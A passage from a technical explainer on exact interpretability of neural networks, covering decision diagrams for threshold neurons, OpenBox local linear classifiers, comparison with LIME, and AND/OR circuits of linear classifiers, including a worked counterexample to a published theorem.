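- A total of 3 leads to a question about c. If c is true, the total is 6 and the answer is yes. If c is false, d can't add enough and the answer is no.

The total after b is 3 if only a is true or if only b is true. Only the total affects the remaining steps, so both cases lead to the same question about c. The finished diagram has one question about a, two about b, one about c and none about d, and it matches the neuron on every input.

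If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, the size of the diagram and the time to build it depend on how many different running totals are possible. For n inputs, both grow at most in proportion to n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of all the weights and the threshold. For a neuron with 256 inputs and weights no larger than 100, W is at most about 25,000 plus the threshold, so the diagram needs at most several million questions. The neuron has 2^256 possible inputs, too many for any computer to list.

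Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so Shi and colleagues multiply them by a constant and drop the remaining decimals. The resulting diagram is exact for the rounded neuron but only approximate for the original. Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. They tried this on single neurons trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two gave 98.6%. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) notes that some linear classifiers need diagrams of exponential size, so a method that compiles every linear classifier efficiently must approximate some of them.

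Binarized networks, as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) defines them, have only weights of 1 or −1, so they avoid the rounding problem and each neuron is exactly an M-of-N rule. For example, a + b − c ≥ 1 means "at least two of a, b, not-c". *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) also describes each hidden neuron as a simple threshold test on the set of active inputs.

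To explain a whole network, Shi and colleagues connect the neurons' circuits the way the neurons are connected, then compile the result into a more flexible kind of diagram called a sentential decision diagram. They tested this on small image networks that they trained with smooth activation functions and then converted to threshold units. The diagrams match the converted networks exactly but may not match the networks as trained.

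| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

A person can't take in a diagram with 5,900 nodes, but a computer can use it to answer questions that would otherwise be very hard. One is how many inputs get a yes, which is hard to count even for a single linear classifier. Once the diagram exists, the time needed to count them is proportional to its size.

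For one image of a zero, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the output "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels were. When Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a one, the network still classified the image as a zero. They also compared the two networks that distinguished ones from twos. Across all possible images, it took an average of 11.77 pixel changes to reverse the first network's output and 3.62 to reverse the second's. On real test images, the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

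### The same rule in different notations

How long a rule is depends heavily on how we write it. Suppose a neuron has 11 true/false inputs and outputs the majority vote:

| Notation | Size |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule | one line: "at least 6 of these 11" |
| Decision diagram | 36 questions |
| OR of ANDs | 462 ANDs, each with six inputs |

The diagram only has to track how many yes and no votes it has seen. It stops when either count reaches six, so until then each count is between zero and five, which gives 36 combinations. An OR of ANDs needs a separate AND for each of the 462 groups of six inputs that could form the majority. None can be left out, because when only the six inputs in one group vote yes, only that group's AND is satisfied.

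*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) treats each AND in such a formula as a human-readable rule. Each of the 462 ANDs is readable on its own, but someone who read them all might still not notice that they add up to a majority vote. Towell and Shavlik found in practice that single AND rules were often easier to understand than single M-of-N rules, but whole sets of M-of-N rules were usually easier because they were so much shorter. They also used an artificial task, the second MONKS problem, where the answer is yes if exactly two of six statements are true. Writing this as an OR of ANDs takes 15 rules with six conditions each, while with counts it reduces to "at least two, and not at least three".

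Logical formulas are sometimes clearer than threshold rules. For example, "(A and B) or (C and D)" is easy to read, but no single linear classifier can compute it. A large number of threshold rules may therefore mean that the network is complicated, or only that the notation doesn't suit it.

### Hidden neurons without names

In Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, the top rule is "promoter if minus-35 and minus-10". A biologist can read it because minus-35 and minus-10 are two regions where a protein binds to the DNA, whereas "neuron 17 and neuron 42" would explain very little.

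Towell and Shavlik had names for their neurons because they built the network from existing rules. Their method assumes that training leaves the meanings of the neurons mostly unchanged, which was usually true in the networks they examined. But if the original rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may repurpose a named neuron to represent it, making the name misleading. Most networks are initialized with random weights, so their neurons start without names.

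One option is to eliminate the hidden neurons by substituting their rules into the rules of later layers, until only the original inputs remain. The result can be enormous. Suppose each neuron outputs true if at least two of its three inputs are true, and no two neurons share an input. The table shows how an equivalent OR of ANDs grows with the number of layers:

| Layers | Original inputs | M-of-N rules | Equivalent ANDs |
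|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 14,348,907 |

A reader can take the four-layer network as either 40 short rules, 13 of which refer to unnamed neurons, or 14 million ANDs of familiar inputs. In real networks, neurons also share inputs, so the reader has to work out how their outputs depend on each other.

Another approach is to design the network so that its hidden neurons are easier to name. *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) applies a threshold to each input before adding up the results, so that each later unit checks how many rules in the previous layer are true. In its example, which solves the "exactly two of six" problem, one hidden unit checks for at least two, another checks for at most two, and the output requires both. These units are easy to name from their rules. But a unit several layers deep would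 be a count of counts of counts, which is a correct description but not a concept anyone would recognise. The last layer also gives its inputs different weights, so describing it completely can take up to 2^n cases for n inputs.

*From Constraints to Causality* (2026) finds the neuron responsible for a change in a binarized network's decision by comparing how the network processes two inputs. An engineer can use this to trace a fault, but still has to find out what the neuron responds to in order to understand the fault.

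Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules method produces exact rules in terms of the original inputs and also works for ReLU networks. Every input feature must have a fixed set of categories. Because a ReLU neuron can output more than true or false, the method records a linear formula for each neuron and the combinations of categories for which the formula holds. It then combines these records layer by layer. In a toy example with two hidden neurons, it reduces a tomato classifier to the rule "ripe if the tomato is red and either medium or big".

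On real data the lists were much longer. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next. One of them used nine features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its exact list had 12,802 rules for predicting yes. Memorising every combination of features labelled yes in the training data would take 1,793 rules. The list is so long partly because the method considers the features in a fixed order, which splits broad rules into several narrow ones.

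Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example cut the list to 553. These rules still agreed with the network on 99.2% of the test cases and on 98.2% of the cases the network got wrong. For the car network, the same filter cut the list only from 182 rules to 163, but agreement fell to 94.5% overall and to 53.8% on the network's mistakes.

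## One linear classifier for each region of the input

Logical rules suit inputs that are true or false or fall into a few categories. For inputs that can take any value in a range, such as pixel brightness, a ReLU network offers another readable unit, the local linear classifier that it equals within one linear region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, a method that computes these local classifiers exactly. The weights of the local classifier for an input then explain the network's decision on that input.

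### From an activation pattern to a linear classifier

OpenBox first runs the network on an input to find the activation pattern. With that pattern fixed, the network is a single weighted sum plus a constant.

The three-neuron example network was N(x) = R(x1) + R(x2) − R(x1 + x2 − 2) − 1. At the input (5, −1), the sums inside the three ReLUs are 5, −1 and 2, so the pattern is 101. Multiplying each sum by 1 if its neuron is on, or by 0 if it is off, gives

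1·x1 + 0·x2 − 1·(x1 + x2 − 2) − 1 = 1 − x2

At (5, −1) this formula gives 2, which is also the network's output.

Deeper networks need the same step once per layer. With two hidden layers, let W1, W2 and W3 be the weights of successive layers and b1, b2 and b3 their biases. Each W is a matrix, a table with one row of weights per neuron. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* writes the pattern as two further matrices, D1 and D2, which have the 1s and 0s of each hidden layer on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D1 keeps the sums of the first-layer neurons that are on and sets the others to zero, just as the ReLUs do. The network's output is therefore

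W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

Multiplying this out gives w·x + b, where

w = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

Chu and colleagues give each neuron a slope and an intercept instead of a 1 or 0, so their version also covers other activation functions made of straight pieces. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the formula to convolutional, recurrent and graph networks.

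The networks that Chu and colleagues explain have two outputs, one score for each class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Each class has its own list of weights, and OpenBox presents each list as the explanation for its class. But the network's answer depends only on which score is higher, so a pixel that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the answer, however large its weights are. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, avoid this problem by subtracting one list from the other, which leaves a single linear classifier.

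### Why each region has flat sides

The sum in each first-layer neuron is a linear function of the input, so requiring the neuron to be on, or off, is one linear inequality. Once we know which first-layer neurons are on, the sums in the second layer are linear functions of the input too, and each second-layer neuron adds another inequality. The same reasoning carries on through the network. Each inequality admits the inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. (Some of these shapes extend to infinity.)

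A region therefore has one inequality per hidden neuron, but some of them usually follow from the others. The pattern 101 requires x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 2. The last two already force x1 above 2, so the first is redundant. OpenBox removes redundant inequalities like this one. For N, that leaves the following:

| Pattern | Inequalities | N(x) in the region | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | yes or no |
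| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | 1 | always yes |
| 100 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 − 1 | yes or no |
| 101 | x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | 1 − x2 | always yes |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x2 − 1 | yes or no |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | 1 − x1 | always yes |
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −1 | always no |

The eighth pattern, 001, never occurs, because two inputs that are zero or negative can't add up to more than 2.

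An explanation needs the inequalities as well as the weights. Someone who knew only the formula 1 − x2 might apply it to the input (5, 2), get −1 and expect a no. But (5, 2) is in the region with the pattern 111, where N outputs 1 and the answer is yes. Both weights are zero in that region, so only the inequalities explain the answer.

Chu and colleagues interpret the classifier's weights to explain how the network labels an input. They also interpret the weights in the inequalities, which they call polytope boundary features, to explain why the input falls in its region.

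### Exact weights that mislead about the answer

At (5, −1), the local classifier has a weight of 0 on x1 and −1 on x2. Small changes to x1 therefore don't affect the score, and small increases in x2 lower it. But it would be wrong to conclude that x1 doesn't matter to the answer and that x2 counts against a yes.

Raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 1. Raising it further takes the input into the region 111, where the score stays at 1. Lowering x2 never lowers the score, so no change to x2 alone can produce a no. Lowering x1 to 0.5 does produce a no, with a score of −0.5, even though x1 has a weight of zero in the original region.

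Only three of the seven regions contain part of the decision boundary. In the other four, the local weights describe how the score varies among inputs that all get the same answer. Chu and colleagues suggest that in such regions the local classifier captures features that the inputs of the class have in common. Region 101 of N is a counterexample, because its inputs have a large x1 in common and the local classifier ignores x1.

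The problem comes from the third neuron, which lowers the score when x1 + x2 exceeds 2, but never by enough to change the answer. Without this neuron, N would have four regions and would still give each input the answer it gives now.

### Small networks trained on points and clothes

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on three tasks. One used 20,000 artificial points in a plane. The other two used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. In one, the network had to tell ankle boots from bags, and in the other, coats from pullovers. Each had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images.

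| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Patterns found | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | 22 | 266 | 2^22 (about 4.2 million) |
| Boots or bags | 784 | 10 | 78 | 2^10 (1,024) |
| Coats or pullovers | 784 | 10 | 23 | 2^10 (1,024) |

The limits assume that every neuron can switch on or off independently of the others. Chu and colleagues attribute the much lower counts to the fact that later neurons depend on earlier ones.

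But that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenBox looks only for patterns that occur in the training data. The first hidden layer of each clothing network has eight neurons, each with a different weighted sum of 784 pixels. If the pixels may take any value, these sums can normally be positive or negative in any combination, which gives 256 patterns for the first layer alone. Many of them probably occur only on images unlike any in the dataset, or need brightness values that no image has. Still, the 23 local classifiers fully describe the coat network only on the images it was trained on.

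Each explanation is still exact. When a new image has a new pattern, OpenBox computes another local classifier and adds it to the list. But someone who has read the whole list may not know what the network will do with the next image.

### The comparison with LIME

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME needs no access to the network's weights. It makes altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so Chu and colleagues used 600 randomly chosen images from each clothing task.

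The predictions of LIME's linear models differed somewhat from the network's on boots and bags, and were very different on coats and pullovers. Some of its predictions fell below 0 or above 1, although they were meant to approximate a probability. OpenBox matched the network on every image, as the mathematics guarantees, so this part of the comparison mainly measures LIME's error.

The other part tested whether similar images get similar explanations. For each image, Chu and colleagues found the most similar other image and compared the two lists of weights by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. With OpenBox, the similarity was 1 for about half the images, because those images and their neighbours were in the same region. The other half had different explanations from their nearest neighbours, even though the network had only ten hidden neurons.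 LIME's similarities were clearly lower than OpenBox's. But a method that returned the same weights for every image would get a perfect score on this test, so similar explanations aren't necessarily good ones.

With LIME, it is hard to choose how much to alter the input. Cong and colleagues point out that altered copies far from the original may fall into other regions, where the network uses different weights. If the copies are too close to the original, their outputs hardly differ and rounding errors spoil the result.

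The paper's own method, OpenAPI, also uses only the network's outputs, but it can check whether its sample points are close enough to the input. Inside one region, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the input. For an input of 784 pixels, this function has 784 weights and a bias, so there are 785 unknowns. OpenAPI picks 785 random points in a small cube around the input. These points and the input itself give 786 equations, one more than it needs to solve for the unknowns. If a single set of weights and a bias satisfies all the equations, it is almost certainly the right one. If none does, the points probably come from several regions, so OpenAPI halves the width of the cube and tries again. An outsider can therefore recover the exact local classifier without seeing the network's weights, provided that the service returns precise probabilities.

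### Cluttered weights and a constrained network

To see whether people could read the local classifiers, Chu and colleagues displayed the weights as pictures. For boots and bags, the weights highlighted recognisable parts, such as the heel and ankle of a boot. For coats and pullovers, the weights were cluttered and hard to interpret.

Chu and colleagues then trained new networks with two constraints: weights could not be negative, and training favoured weights of zero. The local weights became much cleaner and picked out the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Accuracy hardly changed:

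| Model | Boots or bags, test accuracy | Coats or pullovers, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one linear classifier) | 0.997 | 0.839 |
| ReLU network | 0.999 | 0.868 |
| ReLU network, non-negative and sparse | 0.999 | 0.867 |

The researchers themselves judged the pictures easy to understand and did not test this on other people. The constraints also produce a different network, so they are useful to someone about to train one but don't make an existing network easier to read.

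The constrained networks used very few local classifiers. For boots and bags, 7,988 of the 8,000 training images fell in one region, and the remaining 12 fell in two others. For coats and pullovers there were 18 regions, and the largest contained 7,874 images, over 98% of the total.

Chu and colleagues liken this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few awkward images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. Their figures suggest that dividing the images contributed little. The local classifier in the largest coat and pullover region correctly classified 89.4% of its 7,874 training images. Even if it got every other image wrong, it would correctly classify at least 88% of all 8,000. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier, reached only 84.7% on the same 8,000 images. A single linear classifier could therefore do considerably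 better than the one logistic regression found, and most of the network's advantage in training accuracy did not depend on having several regions.

With few regions, the explanations are short, but still too long for a person to check by hand. For the largest coat and pullover region, Chu and colleagues list four inequalities, which together with the local classifier make five weighted sums over 784 pixels. The pictures of these weights look clean because many of the weights are zero or close to it. A reader can see from the pictures which parts of the image matter, but can hardly work out whether a particular garment will pass the threshold.

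### Hacking and debugging

If a list of weights correctly identifies what drives a decision, altering the pixels with the largest weights should change the network's output. Chu and colleagues used this test to compare OpenBox with LIME on the constrained networks. They blacked out the top-ranked pixels in each sampled image, then measured how far the predicted probability moved and how many images changed class. For any given number of pixels, OpenBox's ranking had a larger average effect than LIME's. The difference was greater for boots and bags, where the network gave nearly every image a probability close to 0 or 1. Such outputs hardly respond to small alterations, which leaves LIME little information for estimating its weights.

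These networks were an easy case for local weights. Nearly all the training images share one region, so an image with some pixels blacked out has a good chance of staying in it. In a network with many regions, blacking out even a few pixels may move the image to a region with different weights.

Cong and colleagues ran a similar test on unconstrained networks with 484 hidden neurons, altering up to 200 pixels per image. Their exact weights beat the other methods most of the time. So the weights remain useful outside the region where they are exact, but no theorem guarantees this.

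The debugging test is weaker evidence. It consists of four misclassified images with a commentary on each. Chu and colleagues say the network labelled one coat a pullover because the coat's scattered pattern overlapped with more of the pullover weights than the coat weights. The network also labelled a pullover with a white collar and breast as a coat. These explanations are plausible, and they rely on the weights the network effectively used, but Chu and colleagues wrote them after seeing the mistakes. A stronger test would use the weights to predict which new images the network will misclassify, or to correct the fault.

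### More neurons and smaller regions

OpenBox works for a network of any size, but each explanation applies to fewer inputs as the regions shrink. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* applied the same derivation to a network with 160 hidden neurons that predicts credit risk from 35 inputs. The roughly 7,900 training records produced 7,423 different activation patterns, so at least 6,900 regions contained a single record. In 98.2% of regions, every record had the same outcome. A reader would need almost one local classifier per customer to cover the whole dataset. The paper describes the local models of such small regions as unreliable and merges them into larger neighbours. After merging, a single refitted logistic regression predicted about as well as the network on this dataset, but a refitted model no longer matches the network exactly.

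The paper had more success with a home-loan network that had only ten hidden neurons and 62 regions. Its inputs had familiar meanings, such as the borrower's credit score, and the paper compared each input's weight across regions. If an input's weight is positive in every region, raising that input always raises the network's score. The loan network predicted a lower risk of default for people with higher credit scores, as a bank would expect. Comparing weights across regions is more informative than looking at one region at a time, but it too describes the score rather than the answer. In N, the weight of x1 is 1 in some regions, 0 in others and −1 in the region 011, yet raising x1 never turns a yes into a no.

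Small regions also make explanations unstable. The weights can jump at a border between regions even though the score does not. At (5, −0.01), N has a weight of −1 on x2. At (5, 0.01), the weight is 0, although the score has only fallen from 1.01 to 1.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to compute the distance from an input to the nearest border. For each neuron, we divide the absolute value of its sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights that connect it to the input within the region. The smallest result is the distance. At (5, −1), the three neurons of N give 5/1, 1/1 and 2/√2, so the nearest border is 1 away and the formula 1 − x2 holds for any smaller step. Reporting this distance with every explanation would show the reader how far the input can move before the weights may change. The paper also proposes rewarding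 larger distances during training, which, like the constraints in OpenBox, means training a different network.

In the 484-neuron networks of Cong and colleagues, some images lay very close to a border between regions. They changed one pixel at a time by 0.0001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is about 1/40 of the smallest possible brightness change in an ordinary 8-bit image. For about 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the handwritten digits, at least one of these changes moved the image into another region. OpenAPI needed ten or eleven attempts on average to find a cube that stayed inside a region, and by then the cube was less than 1/500 as wide as the full range of brightness.

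### Later explanations built on the same idea

A local classifier adds up the contributions of all the active neurons, which can hide strong effects that cancel. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead follows selected paths through some of the active neurons to separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it. At (5, −1), for example, the path through N's first neuron contributes x1, and the path through its third neuron contributes −(x1 + x2 − 2). The x1 terms cancel, so the local classifier gives x1 a weight of zero even though x1 affects the score along both paths. Looking at the paths separately reveals these effects, but it gives the reader more formulas to combine.

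For a given input text, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a nearly exact linear map from a language model's input to its prediction. The map has a separate matrix for each token. Every matrix depends on the whole text, so the same matrices may not apply if a word changes.

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, make the inequalities the main part of the explanation. To explain an output, they list the inequalities for the region, add the condition that the chosen class has the highest score, and remove whatever is redundant. For N at (5, −1), this leaves x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 2. The condition 1 − x2 ≥ 0 is removed because it follows from x2 ≤ 0, which also removes the misleading weight. Woods and colleagues concede that such explanations get longer with more neurons or inputs and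 are "arguably not very satisfying", and they have not yet tested them on users.

The method also explains why the network didn't give the other output. If no input in the current region gets the other output, the method tries regions whose patterns differ by one neuron, then by two, and so on. Once it finds a region where the other output occurs, it gives the inequalities that separate the two regions as the explanation. Starting from the pattern 101 in N, it would find the region 100, which contains some inputs with the answer no. The two patterns differ only in the third neuron, so the explanation would be that x1 + x2 is greater than 2. But (2.5, −1) is on the other side of that border and still gets a yes. The border between the regions is correct, but the third neuron, which creates it, never affects the answer.

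## An exact AND/OR circuit with linear classifiers as its atoms

The third neuron of the example network, N(x) = R(x1) + R(x2) − R(x1 + x2 − 2) − 1, never affects the answer, so an explanation of the answer alone could leave it out. Snyder and Vishwanath explain only the answer, with a circuit of ANDs and ORs whose atoms are linear classifiers of the original input. For N the circuit is

[x1 ≥ 1] OR [x2 ≥ 1] OR [x1 + x2 ≥ 1]

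N has seven linear regions, but this rule has only three parts. Each part applies to every input, so a reader never has to work out which region an input is in.

### Treating on and off as a choice

The derivation starts by writing R(z) as the larger of 0 (off) and z (on). If the neuron's output has a positive weight, we get the right score by trying both settings and keeping the higher result. If the weight is negative, we keep the lower result, because −R(z) is the smaller of 0 and −z.

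In N, the first two neurons have positive weights and the third has a negative one. Trying every combination of settings gives eight linear formulas:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron off | Third neuron on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | 1 − x1 − x2 |
| on | off | x1 − 1 | 1 − x2 |
| off | on | x2 − 1 | 1 − x1 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |

To find N(x), we take the smaller number in each row and then the largest of those four. At (5, −1), the smaller numbers are −3, 2, −4 and 1. The largest is 2, which is the value of N there.

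If we need only a yes or no from N, we can replace the numbers with true and false. The largest of the four results is at least zero if any of them is, and the smaller of two numbers is at least zero only if both numbers are. So N outputs yes exactly when some row has both entries at or above zero, which is an OR of ANDs. Snyder and Vishwanath remark that there is "essentially nothing to prove" in this step, although the whole method depends on it.

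The first row can never succeed, because −1 is always negative. In the last row, the second entry is always positive, so only the first one matters. That leaves

([x1 ≥ 1] AND [x2 ≤ 1]) OR ([x2 ≥ 1] AND [x1 ≤ 1]) OR [x1 + x2 ≥ 1]

This circuit gives the right answer on every input, but it has five atoms, and three would do.

### Repeating the step layer by layer

With more hidden layers, the same step starts at the output and works backwards. Take a small network with two hidden layers that simplifies to 1 − R(x2 − R(x1)). The outer ReLU has a negative weight, so the score is the smaller of 1 (off) and 1 − x2 + R(x1) (on). In the second formula R(x1) has a plus sign, because the two minus signs in front of it cancel. It is therefore the larger of 1 − x2 and 1 − x2 + x1. The network answers yes when

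[1 ≥ 0] AND ([x2 ≤ 1] OR [x2 ≤ x1 + 1])

and the first condition is always true, so two atoms remain.

In a larger network, an early neuron can raise the score along one path and lower it along another. Snyder and Vishwanath therefore give every neuron two on/off settings. They write μ for the settings used where neurons raise the score, and τ for those used where neurons lower it. Fixing all the settings removes the ReLUs and makes the score a linear formula, P(μ, τ, x).

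Theorem 1 covers any fully connected ReLU network, meaning one in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. If it has d hidden layers, then

N(x) = max over μ(d), min over τ(d), …, max over μ(1), min over τ(1) of P(μ, τ, x)

where μ(d) and τ(d) are the settings for the last hidden layer and μ(1) and τ(1) are those for the first. Replacing each max with OR, each min with AND, and P with the atom [P ≥ 0] gives a circuit for the answer.

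The proof also shows that when τ matches the input's actual activation pattern, P is at most N(x) for every μ, and when μ matches it, P is at least N(x) for every τ. P therefore equals N(x) when both match.

Other researchers have used similar forms. *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) applies a theorem, published by Ovchinnikov in 2002, that any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of its linear pieces. Every atom would then be a local linear classifier from some region of the network, whereas Theorem 1 also produces formulas like 1 − x1 − x2, which N never uses. In *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) prove that every ReLU network is a minimum of maximums. They use this form to compute the worst that an attacker could do by altering an input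 within set limits, which doesn't require anyone to read the formulas. *Disjunctive Normal Networks* (2014) trains a smoothed OR of ANDs of linear classifiers from the start, so no translation is needed.

Theorem 1 is exact but useless for explaining most networks, because each hidden neuron has two settings that can each be on or off, which multiplies the number of combinations by four. Ten hidden neurons give more than a million combinations.

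### Keeping only the patterns at the decision boundary

Theorem 2 is meant to shorten the circuit by keeping only the boundary patterns, which are the activation patterns that occur both among inputs that get a yes and among inputs that get a no. For N, these are 100, 010 and 110. The third neuron is off in all of them, so the last column of the table disappears. Each pattern has at least one of the first two neurons on, so the first row disappears too. The remaining entries are x1 − 1, x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 − 1, which give the three-atom circuit above.

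The shorter circuit preserves the answer but not the score. At (5, −1), the largest of the three remaining formulas is 4, while N outputs 2.

Losing the score is an improvement for someone who only wants to understand the answer. At (5, −1), where the local classifier's weights are misleading, the circuit correctly shows that the answer is yes because x1 is at least 1, and that no change to x2 can reverse it. The answer would be no only if all three atoms were false.

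N's three atoms happen to be the local linear classifiers of its three boundary regions. In general, however, μ and τ can come from different boundary patterns, so some atoms may be formulas that the network never uses. A network with B boundary patterns can have up to B² atoms.

### A network for which the shortcut fails

Boundary patterns are enough for networks with one hidden layer. Take any input x that gets a yes, and any boundary pattern τ. Some input z has the pattern τ and gets a no. The straight line from z to x crosses the decision boundary at some point v, with pattern ν. The formula P(ν, τ) is negative at z, because τ is the actual pattern there, and zero or more at v, because ν is the actual pattern there. The formula is linear, so it can't become negative again between v and x, and it therefore gives a yes at x.

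So for every τ there is some ν that gives a yes, but an OR of ANDs needs a single ν that works for every τ. With one hidden layer, μ and τ contribute separate sums to P, so the ν that contributes most at x works for every τ. In deeper networks the settings of different layers multiply each other, and the argument no longer holds.

As printed, Theorem 2 covers networks of any depth, and that is too broad. Here is a counterexample with one input, four neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

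M(x) = R(R(x + 10) + 2R(x) − 4R(x − 1)) + R(1 − 10R(3 − x)) − 9

M answers yes exactly when x is between −1 and 6, so it has two boundary patterns, one at each end. At x = −1, the neurons R(x) and R(x − 1) and the second outer neuron are off, and the rest are on. At x = 6, only R(3 − x) is off. Combining the two patterns gives four formulas:

| | τ from the pattern at −1 | τ from the pattern at 6 |
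|---|---|---|
| μ from the pattern at −1 | x + 1 | 5 − 3x |
| μ from the pattern at 6 | 13x − 28 | 6 − x |

Both entries in the first row are at least zero when x is between −1 and about 1.67, and both entries in the second row are at least zero when x is between about 2.15 and 6. The circuit therefore outputs no when x is between about 1.67 and 2.15. But M(2) = 12 + 0 − 9 = 3, which is a yes.

Snyder and Vishwanath's proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. They appear to make the mistake described above, finding a μ that works for one τ and then assuming it works for every τ.

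Exact circuits are still available despite the error. Theorem 1 is unaffected, and the paper also proves a safer version of Theorem 2, in which μ ranges over every pattern that occurs among yes inputs and τ over every pattern that occurs among no inputs. For N, this means six patterns for μ and four for τ, instead of three for each. But this version includes many patterns far from the boundary, which Theorem 2 was meant to leave out.

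For a deep network, then, someone has to check that the short circuit matches. Snyder and Vishwanath did this for one trained network with two inputs by plotting its output beside the circuit's, and the signs agreed everywhere.

### How few atoms an exact circuit can have

The shape of a network's decision boundary limits how short the circuit can be, whichever method builds it. Suppose a finite AND/OR circuit of linear classifiers matches the network exactly. Each atom's output changes only at its own hyperplane. If a point lies on none of these hyperplanes, every atom's output is constant within some small distance of it, and so is the circuit's. Every point of the decision boundary must therefore lie on at least one atom's hyperplane.

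With two inputs, a flat piece of the boundary is a line segment. Any line other than the one containing the segment crosses it at one point at most, so no finite number of other lines can cover it. The same holds with more inputs, where a different hyperplane meets a flat piece only in a slice with no area. So the hyperplane containing each piece must be the boundary of some atom, and the circuit needs at least one atom for every distinct hyperplane on its boundary.

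The boundary of N runs along the three lines x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1. An exact circuit for N needs at least three atoms, so the one above uses as few as possible. If a network's boundary is a single straight line, one atom is enough, however many neurons and regions the network has.

The network is linear within each region, so each region contains at most one flat piece of the boundary. *On the Compressive Power of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2017) uses this fact to bound the number of pieces for networks with one hidden layer. The same fact means that a circuit needs no more hyperplanes than there are boundary patterns. It may need fewer, because pieces in different regions can lie on the same hyperplane.

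The hyperplanes on the boundary are also the only ones a circuit needs, except for inputs exactly on them. The full hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, none of which contains both yes and no inputs. We can describe each yes cell with an AND of inequalities and join the cells with an OR. But such a circuit may use the same atoms many times, since ten lines can cut a plane into up to 56 cells. The number of atoms is therefore a poor measure of how hard the circuit is to follow. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) raises a similar doubt about counting the pieces of a boundary, because the count doesn't reflect how the pieces fit together.

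This limit also helps explain what Snyder and Vishwanath mean when they say that atoms cannot be further decomposed. Their procedure stops at linear classifiers because no ReLUs are left to expand. No AND/OR combination of other linear classifiers could replace an atom, because none of those classifiers would have the atom's hyperplane.

But that depends on the language used. In ordinary arithmetic, x1 + x2 is a sum of two simpler terms, and an atom that takes a photograph as its input is a sum of hundreds of terms. When the inputs are true or false, a single threshold rule can be equivalent to hundreds of ANDs, as in the earlier example of a majority vote with 11 inputs. The definition of an atom doesn't guarantee that it is readable. A combination of atoms may be easier to understand than the atoms in it. For example, four tilted lines can enclose a small diamond, and "inside the diamond"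 is a simpler idea than any of the four inequalities.

### Nine networks with two inputs

Snyder and Vishwanath trained networks with three, six and nine hidden layers on three sets of points in a plane. A straight line could separate the classes in the first set. The second and third sets added more complicated arrangements. For each network, Snyder and Vishwanath counted the activation patterns at the boundary and the patterns overall:

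| Hidden layers | Parameters | Simplest data | Harder data | Hardest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 1 of 36 | 10 of 121 | 38 of 247 |
| 6 | 517 | 2 of 80 | 8 of 166 | 19 of 507 |
| 9 | 1,743 | 2 of 167 | 6 of 622 | 144 of 2,884 |

The total number of patterns always rises with the size of the network, but the number at the boundary mostly doesn't, and on the middle dataset it falls. The best example is the nine-layer network, which has 622 patterns but only six at the boundary. Its circuit is an OR of six linear classifiers, some of them partly redundant, and a person can draw it as six shaded half-planes.

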